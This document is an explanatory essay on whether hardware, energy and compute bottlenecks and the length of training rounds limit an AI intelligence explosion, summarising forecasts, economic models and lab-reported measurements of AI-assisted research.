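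Turbine makers can't keep up with demand either. GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026) and expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026 (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*). Siemens Energy has a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts and waits of three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026). It plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, or only about 11% a year.

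Worldwide turbine orders exceed 100 gigawatts a year, while factories can make 60 to 70, so the backlog grows by about half a year's production every year. The investment bank Jefferies expects capacity to reach 111 gigawatts by 2030, below the expected demand of 129. But Wood Mackenzie forecast that waiting times would begin to fall by 2027. That could happen if customers cancel orders, since many data-centre plans are speculative.

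Texas shows how uncertain those plans are, and how a political decision can add to the delay. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to connect to the state's grid, and ERCOT, the grid operator, postponed its first group study of large power users. Connection requests totalled an estimated 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to Walton (2026), *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. ERCOT also stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. In September it conditionally placed projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from the study.

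Abbott separately halted environmental permits for data centres in September. Regulators resumed issuing them on 16 November, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. Abbott lost his bid for re-election, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

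Spending is still rising. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so supply is limiting at least some of the spending. Money could also run short. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. A year earlier, they had $36 billion left over.

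### Is the 2030 projection still on track?

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It estimated the power needed as follows:

1. The run would be about 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts.
2. Chips would be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
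3. The run would therefore need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expected the best-supplied US company to have about 8 gigawatts available across several sites, with a range of 2 to 45. The training run would need about 20 million H100-equivalent chips. The median forecast was that 100 million could be available for training, so power looked like a tighter constraint than chip supply.

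Training runs have grown roughly as projected. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and growth of fourfold a year from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2029. Epoch AI estimates that the first six buildings on the Abilene campus already provide 618 megawatts, which is about a tenth of the power a run of that size would need. The study left open whether developers would invest hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, but four companies are now spending more than $700 billion in a single year.

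But supply is tighter than Epoch AI expected. It thought developers could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, but a large gas turbine ordered in the United States now would arrive after 2030. Memory factories started now might not produce much before then either. The supply for a 2030 training run will therefore come mostly from equipment and factories already ordered or under construction, plus faster options such as solar panels, batteries and small turbines. The projection still looks achievable, but mainly for a company that has already reserved equipment and factory output.

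A shortage need not delay AI progress if there is enough spare capacity at the start. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives an illustrative scenario in which software alone would take about 12 years to get from one level of ability to a higher one that needs 100 times the computation. Hardware grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If the world has eight times the computation it needs at the first level, hardware takes

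ln(100/8)/0.25 ≈ 10 years

to catch up and causes no delay. If it has only twice as much, hardware takes about 16 years and adds four to the wait. With hardware doubling every year, even the second case would cause no delay.

In this scenario, a shortage prevents companies from deploying a better system but doesn't slow the research that produces it. This assumption is probably too optimistic for today's AI companies, which need the same scarce chips for experiments. Burtsev acknowledges that computation can also affect research, but leaves this out to keep the scenario simple.

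### Factories that robots build

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over chip research before it takes over chip production, which involves far more physical work. They give the chip technology loop a 65% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. Historically, each doubling of spending on hardware research has brought about five doublings of computation per dollar. They give the production loop an 80% chance. If robots can build everything in the supply chain, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots would make each doubling faster than the last. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict, and the argument about robots also leaves out shortages of raw materials.

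Robots could relieve the labour shortages that delayed TSMC in Arizona, but they would not by themselves shorten the chemical steps in wafer processing or the wait for a permit. Davidson and colleagues argue that slow parts of the process need not hold back the rest, because AI will speed up the quick parts first and then find ways to shorten the slow ones. This is plausible for something like basic materials science, which contributes to only some of the gains, but less convincing for steps that every chip has to go through, such as wafer processing. In one of their scenarios, delays keep growth at about its 2020–2024 pace at first, and it becomes extremely fast only later.

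Davidson and colleagues point to fruit flies as evidence that production could eventually double within days. At 29 °C a fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours, and each new fly has a brain. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that flexible computing hardware might take longer to make. Flies also eat ready-made food, whereas a chip factory needs extremely pure silicon and thousands of specialised parts. The example shows that physics allows something that computes to be copied very quickly, but not that a chip factory could come close to that speed.

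### How far energy would let production grow

Davidson and colleagues estimate the long-run room for chip production from the energy available to run the chips, leaving aside gains in their efficiency:

1. Data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that. AI chips therefore used 0.1% to 0.3% of the total.
2. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%.
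3. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold.

The product is 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they give as roughly 5. Capturing all the Sun's energy would allow a billionfold more, or another 9 orders of magnitude. This is consistent with the Earth intercepting only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 terawatts. To achieve the 3,000-fold increase, solar panels that convert 22% of the light would have to cover about half of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Covering 1% of the surface would produce about 60 times as much electricity as the world uses now. With the 100-fold rise in AI's share, the electricity available to AI would grow by nearly four orders of magnitude.

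Present industry could achieve the first hundredfold increase. It would need between 350 and 1,050 gigawatts of continuous power, or about 5 to 16 years of the world's current turbine production. Solar could supply that power sooner, though running data centres on it would also require a great many batteries. The world installed about 600 gigawatts of panels in 2024, which produce perhaps 100 gigawatts averaged over day and night.

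Growing 300,000-fold takes about 18 doublings. Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year through 2030, and at those rates the 18 doublings would take between 18 and 48 years. If robots had to copy the whole supply chain for each doubling, and each copy took three years, growing that much would take about 55 years. At the fruit flies' rate, it would take about three weeks. Growing another billion-fold, to use the Sun's entire output, would take 30 more doublings, and most of the factories and solar panels would have to be in space.

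## Can better software make up for a fixed stock of chips?

Better software might make up for a fixed stock of chips, but the evidence is too weak to tell. If AI supplied unlimited research labour, progress could keep accelerating or level off at a pace not far above today's, depending on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Current estimates suggest that AI does not yet speed up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, although its contribution is growing.

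### When unlimited labour hits a ceiling

AI research needs labour, to think of ideas and write code, and computation, to test them. The labour can grow even if the stock of chips doesn't. If better software halves the computation needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. But each then has half as much computation for experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard economic formula for it to AI research. If labour L and research computation C have equal weight, research output is

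R = (½Cᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

If C and L both start at 1, R equals 1. σ then determines how far R can rise if L grows while C stays fixed. When σ is 0.5, p is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2/(1 + 1/L), so R stays below 2 however large L gets. When σ is 0.8, p is −1/4 and the upper limit is (½)⁻⁴, or 16. When σ is 1 or more, R has no upper limit.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
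|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. With σ at 0.8, giving computation a weight of three-quarters lowers the ceiling from 16 to about 3, and giving it a weight of one-quarter raises the ceiling to 256.

Even a ceiling of 2 would not stop progress, but it would stop extra labour from speeding it up any further. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms of quality A improve at a rate proportional to

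A^φ × R^λ,

where φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries and λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If σ is below 1, R has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, φ + λ only has to exceed 1, which they consider possible.

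### Four companies and two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. A company that keeps its costs down will use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and σ can be estimated from the size of that shift. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computation. If σ is 2, the company will use four times as much computation per employee as before, but if σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much.

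The study has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods it lists add up to 25. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computation, they got a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a very good replacement for computation. They then counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of the largest models, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

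The same history can support both answers because computation became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Companies shifted their research spending from staff towards computation. If they wanted raw computation, they were switching to the cheaper input, which implies a high σ. But the price of frontier experiments rose faster than wages, so if companies wanted those, the shift suggests that they couldn't do without them.

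The data on research computation are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training computation for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computation for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change over time could distort both results.

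The assumption is a bigger problem for the estimate of −0.10, because it gives every company the same number of frontier experiments every year. Training computation then appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices.

The estimate of 2.58 is fragile as well. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards only, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computation. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling, at roughly 300 times the original output if the weights are equal. (The margin of error includes 1, so this doesn't establish a ceiling either.)

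The sample is too small for any statistical method to give a firm answer. Prices and model sizes followed similar trends at all four companies, so the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would. None of the companies had anything close to a million-fold increase in labour, and σ could be quite different after an increase that large.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company gives randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computation. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

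### Can small experiments replace large ones?

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, but this saving has a limit. In simulations by Luuk, an agent that deliberately chose the best experiment 90% of the time was at most 8.9 times as fast as one that did so 10% of the time, and perfect judgement increased speed by at most another 12%.

AI researchers could also run smaller experiments. If runs with a thousandth of the computation reliably predicted frontier results, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from ever smaller ones. For now, developers still need some large runs to confirm predictions based on small ones.

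With a fixed stock of chips, the number of frontier experiments a company could run would at least stay the same instead of shrinking. The largest training runs would stop growing, so each frontier experiment would stop needing more compute.

Innovations that pay off only at large scale, as the transformer did, are a more serious problem. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which capability equals

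min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100. After that, capability stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms get. But they also suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because computation kept growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have.

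### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues don't need a value for σ, because they look at how strongly one improvement currently leads to the next. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They work out the condition for acceleration with no growth in human labour or chips as follows:

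1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more research effort has brought about 1% more efficiency.
2. Raising a model's score by one ECI point takes about 15% more efficiency, and therefore about 15% more research effort.
3. Progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, a little over half the strength needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

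The conclusion is sensitive to the first step. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each 1% increase in effort brings a smaller efficiency gain, and the threshold is higher.

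Spending data could provide a check. In one version of the model, the gain per point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies imply is between 0.15 and 0.3. For the gain to reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget this way. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share.

The stock of chips isn't fixed, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that companies can use to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the software loop and require the total strength to exceed 1. At 9% a point, the software loop contributes about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.44. Nobody has measured them well enough to know if they do, and they are slower than the software loop because chips take a long time to make.

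### More tasks and cheaper AI labour

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a newer model of a later stage, when AI does nearly all research tasks. It finds that lasting acceleration on fixed chips requires AI both to become able to do more of the tasks and to need less computation for each one.

If AI only comes to need less compute to run, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. At that value, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour, and AI that can do 90% of them raises it at most about 370-fold. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over all of them, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

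On Tadepalli's central estimate, AI's efficiency is improving barely fast enough to make up for a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and it has to become more than twice as efficient to supply the next doubling. The range of tasks AI can do seems to be growing much faster. Tadepalli estimates this growth from METR's time horizons, assuming that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the work that still needs people. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 METR test tasks, and the low end of Tadepalli's range implies only 30%.

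Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The greatest uncertainty is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. The four estimates of this rate behind the central figure range from 1.1 to 3.2 times a year. None of the combinations with the slowest fifth of rates met both conditions, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

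This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' result, because a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation needed for experiments, so it can't show that progress would escape the bottleneck implied by Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10.

### How much spare computation is there?

Burtsev describes the feedback with a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic. Suppose an improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 6%, half of that gain remains after testing and deployment, and the next improvement is 2% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 3%/2%, or 1.5, so the effects grow from one round to the next, whereas they would fade if the number were below 1.

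In the basic version of this model, extra chips make research faster but leave the reproduction number unchanged, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster too. Feedback can speed up progress without becoming self-amplifying. In one scenario where the reproduction number stays below 1, AI reaches the higher of two ability levels after 74 years, compared with 96 years without feedback.

A shortage of hardware can delay both levels. In Burtsev's scenario from the previous section, the higher level takes 100 times as much computation as the lower one. If the world has only three-quarters of the computation needed for the lower level when software reaches it, the shortage delays that level by about 14 months and the higher one by nearly eight years. If hardware stopped growing at eight times the computation needed for the lower level, AI would get less than halfway to the higher one on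 the model's scale of capability. All these values are illustrative.

### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. At level 4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning that AI at least did large parts of it under close direction. None of the work had reached level 5.

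The index measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. Even if Claude led every task in a project, most of the project's time could still be spent waiting for chips. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that AI has sped up progress much less than it has sped up coding. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff estimated a productivity gain of about fourfold. But the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI.

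Part of the gap comes from a shortage of human labour. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reliable AI review would remove that bottleneck, but not a shortage of computation for experiments.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. He also estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate that twice the strength would be enough.

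The companies reported all these figures themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic compiled its index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli adds that the company sorted the work into 378 categories but published neither the list nor the individual ratings. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish about the most advanced work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

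Even accurate figures from one company might not show acceleration across the industry. In Burtsev's model, improvements at one company also help others. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and gain 0.25 from each of the other two. No company could sustain acceleration alone, but the three could together, because the group's reproduction number is 1.1.

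The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks chip or energy shortages are unlikely to stall progress, because it has seen no flattening so far. This is weak evidence about whether better software could make up for a fixed stock of chips, because the stock has been growing throughout. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

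## How does the length of one round limit the growth rate?

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, AI capability can't become infinite in a finite time, although in some standard models it does. If each round also brings the same percentage gain, growth settles into a steady exponential. That could still be extremely fast. Doubling every three months multiplies capability by 16 in a year, and doubling every week multiplies it by 4.5 quadrillion. Nobody knows how short a round could become, because that depends on training, experiments and chip-making rather than on any single physical law.

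### An equation that reaches infinity

Economists and AI researchers often model self-improvement with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is capability, k is a constant and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. When r is 0, A rises by the same amount each year. When r is 1, it grows exponentially. When r is above 1, it reaches infinity at a definite time,

t* = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)),

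where A₀ is the starting level.

This happens because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose r is 2, and k and A₀ are both 1. Going from A to 2A then takes 1/(2A) units of time, so successive doublings take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and infinitely many of them take one unit in total. With r at 1.1, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, but the total is still finite, at ten units. With r at exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and the total has no limit.

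Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate both outcomes with AI researchers that write papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the model reaches infinity at month 8. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. These cases correspond to an r of about 1.4 and 0.4. (Eth and Davidson use the letter r for a different quantity, though its threshold is also 1.)

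The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an argument for r = 2 in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that computer speed, V, grows exponentially with knowledge, W, so V = e^W. If humans add to knowledge at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially over time, much as it has in practice. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V, so dV/dt = V², which is the growth equation with r = 2.

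Early data may not show whether r is above 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for exponents of the form (n + 1)/n and found that growth becomes infinite at time n. With an exponent of 1.01, this happens at time 100. At time 10, after growth of more than 20,000-fold, the curve is only 1.7 times as high as an ordinary exponential.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Researchers use the equation to describe growth before some limit takes effect. But some measures can become infinite without anything strange happening. The average time between a system's mistakes, for example, becomes infinite when it stops making any. METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite if a model reliably did every task of the kind METR tests, even if it lacked other important abilities.

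### Why rounds change the result

The growth equation assumes that every gain immediately speeds up further work. Ord objected in August 2026 that improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time. A new model can't help build its successor until it has finished training.

With r = 2 and rounds one unit long, the equation becomes

A(next) = A + A².

Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five rounds. In the continuous equation, it would have reached infinity by the end of the first round. In the version with rounds, capability is always finite, because only a finite number of rounds can fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that capability also stays finite in a continuous equation where progress depends on capability a fixed time earlier.

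Rounds can also get shorter, so Ord proves a more general theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round (its generation time) and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the round lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so larger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Even infinitely many rounds can't raise capability past a fixed level if their gains have a finite total.

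Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Capability never becomes infinite, because the round lengths, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The round lengths add up to about 101 years, and capability becomes infinite at that point.

But these examples also show that the theorem is a poor guide to speed in practice. Starting from A = 1, the process that never reaches infinity passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years, while the one that does reach infinity has risen only to about 70 by year 50. Ord acknowledges that a classification based on infinite growth may not apply to a process that stops at some finite level.

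If rounds have a minimum length, the theorem rules out using the continuous equation to predict a date for infinite capability. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* derives a latest possible date when r is above 1. It gets its continuous equation by letting the time between updates shrink to zero, which Ord thinks is unlikely to happen.

### Four years to infinity

Ord credits a simple model of shrinking rounds to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose AI takes over the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

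2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The table compares this with a version in which no round can take less than three months.

| Round | Speed after it | Length with no minimum | Ends at year | Length with a three-month minimum | Ends at year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
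| 5 | 32 | 1.5 months | 3.875 | 3 months | 4 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes | 4, less 2 minutes | 3 months | 7.75 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. At year 4, Solomonoff's model reaches infinity, while the version with a minimum reaches 32. From then on, that version doubles four times a year, so it grows 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start.

According to Ord, Moravec later found that the round lengths can have a finite total even if the speed doesn't double each time. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, the total is about 3.3 years. The total is infinite if the nth generation is only n times as fast.

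### Why some steps stay slow

Ord thinks a minimum is likely because the loops that improve AI take very different amounts of time. A system can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, in seconds. Designing a better pre-training method takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better. Ord expects the gains to run out if an agent keeps rewriting its scaffold while the model stays the same, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

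Long-run growth depends on the fastest loop that keeps producing gains. Suppose capability is growing 16-fold a year and a very fast loop adds a tenfold gain before it runs out. Later milestones then arrive about ten months earlier, but the growth rate returns to 16-fold a year.

Slow steps also limit the benefit of speeding up the others. By Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, if a share p of a process becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

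1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a round consists of 60 days of engineering followed by 60 days of training. If AI does the engineering ten times as fast, the round shrinks from 120 days to 66. If it does the engineering instantly, the round still takes 60 days, so even unlimited engineering speed can only halve it. (Halving the round is worth more than it sounds. If each round doubles capability, annual growth rises from about 8-fold to about 68-fold.)

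The minimum time is firmer for some steps than for others. Processing wafers takes months, but a training run of GPT-4's size could in principle finish within hours if chips were unlimited.

### Could the rounds keep shrinking?

Eth and Davidson expect training runs to become shorter, because developers can use better algorithms to save time instead of training a larger model. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of ten to train a larger system and the remaining factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days. If each run takes 90% as long as the last, an endless series that starts with a two-month run takes 20 months in total. If each run takes 75% as long, the series takes eight months. Developers would also have more reason to choose short runs when progress is fast, because a system that takes months to train could be out of date when it is ready.

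Shortening training runs uses up some of the gains in software efficiency, and *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much this slows acceleration. Its median estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To make the whole round twice as fast, developers also have to halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, developers need two.

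Forethought found a larger delay in a spreadsheet model in which the most recent training run lasted 100 days and software was already improving about ten times as fast as today. Retraining increased the time until modeled growth became infinite from about 5 months to 16. When the initial run lasted 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or large gains come from methods that don't need retraining.

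These calculations are a good reply to the claim that retraining would prevent acceleration, but they don't show that rounds can keep getting shorter forever. Forethought's spreadsheet models retraining as continuous, so it has no separate rounds and no minimum round length. In Eth and Davidson's series, the 100th training run would have to take two and a half minutes. Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point, and Eth and Davidson accept that physical limits would eventually slow progress. How much progress would happen before then is still disputed.

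Growth can also accelerate without shorter rounds if the gain per round increases. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and so on. Nine rounds, or 27 months, then produce 45 doublings, which would take more than 11 years at one doubling per round. As the pattern continues, the time per doubling shrinks towards zero. But each generation would have to find a much larger improvement than the last in the same three months. That seems unlikely to continue for long, since improvements usually get harder to find.

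Fast loops may also matter more than Ord suggests. Eth and Davidson point out that better prompts, scaffolds and short fine-tuning runs need little computation, and that future AI might modify trained models directly or replace training with something else. A more efficient way to run a model could increase the number of AIs doing research almost immediately. Ord's view that such gains would soon run out is a plausible judgement about AI research, but it doesn't follow from his theorem.

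### How far and how fast

Davidson and colleagues add up the level limits of the three feedback loops to estimate how far different kinds of intelligence explosion could go. The table gives their totals. Its last column shows how long it would take to reach each total if capability, measured in effective compute, doubled every three months.

| What improves | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | Years at three months each |
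|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 43 | 11 |
| Software and chip technology | 19 | 63 | 16 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | 24 | 80 | 20 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 33 | 110 | 27 |

The totals are very rough, and three months is too short for the rows that depend on factories, which take years to build.

For software alone, how much a minimum round length matters depends on how soon rounds reach it. Suppose the first training run takes 60 days, each run doubles the software's efficiency, and each takes 90% as long as the last until it reaches a minimum. Ignoring the time for research between runs, 43 doublings would take:

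| Shortest possible run | Runs before the minimum applies | Time for 43 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | – | 1.6 years |
| One day | 39 | 1.6 years |
| One week | 21 | 1.9 years |
| One month | 7 | 3.8 years |
| Two months | 0 | 7.1 years |

A minimum of one week per round rules out infinite growth but adds only about three months to the climb, because software reaches its ceiling soon afterwards. A one-month minimum makes the climb more than twice as long.

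Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human research produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI does more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a steady, much faster exponential rate. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

In the example with a one-month minimum, the acceleration lasts about ten months and the steady phase almost three years. With a one-day minimum, rounds keep getting shorter until capability is four doublings below the ceiling, so there is hardly any steady phase. Ord's sequence also assumes that each round raises capability by roughly the same percentage until it nears the ceiling.

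We can't tell how far growth will accelerate just from seeing that it is accelerating. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential, but capability would still be finite at every date. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.
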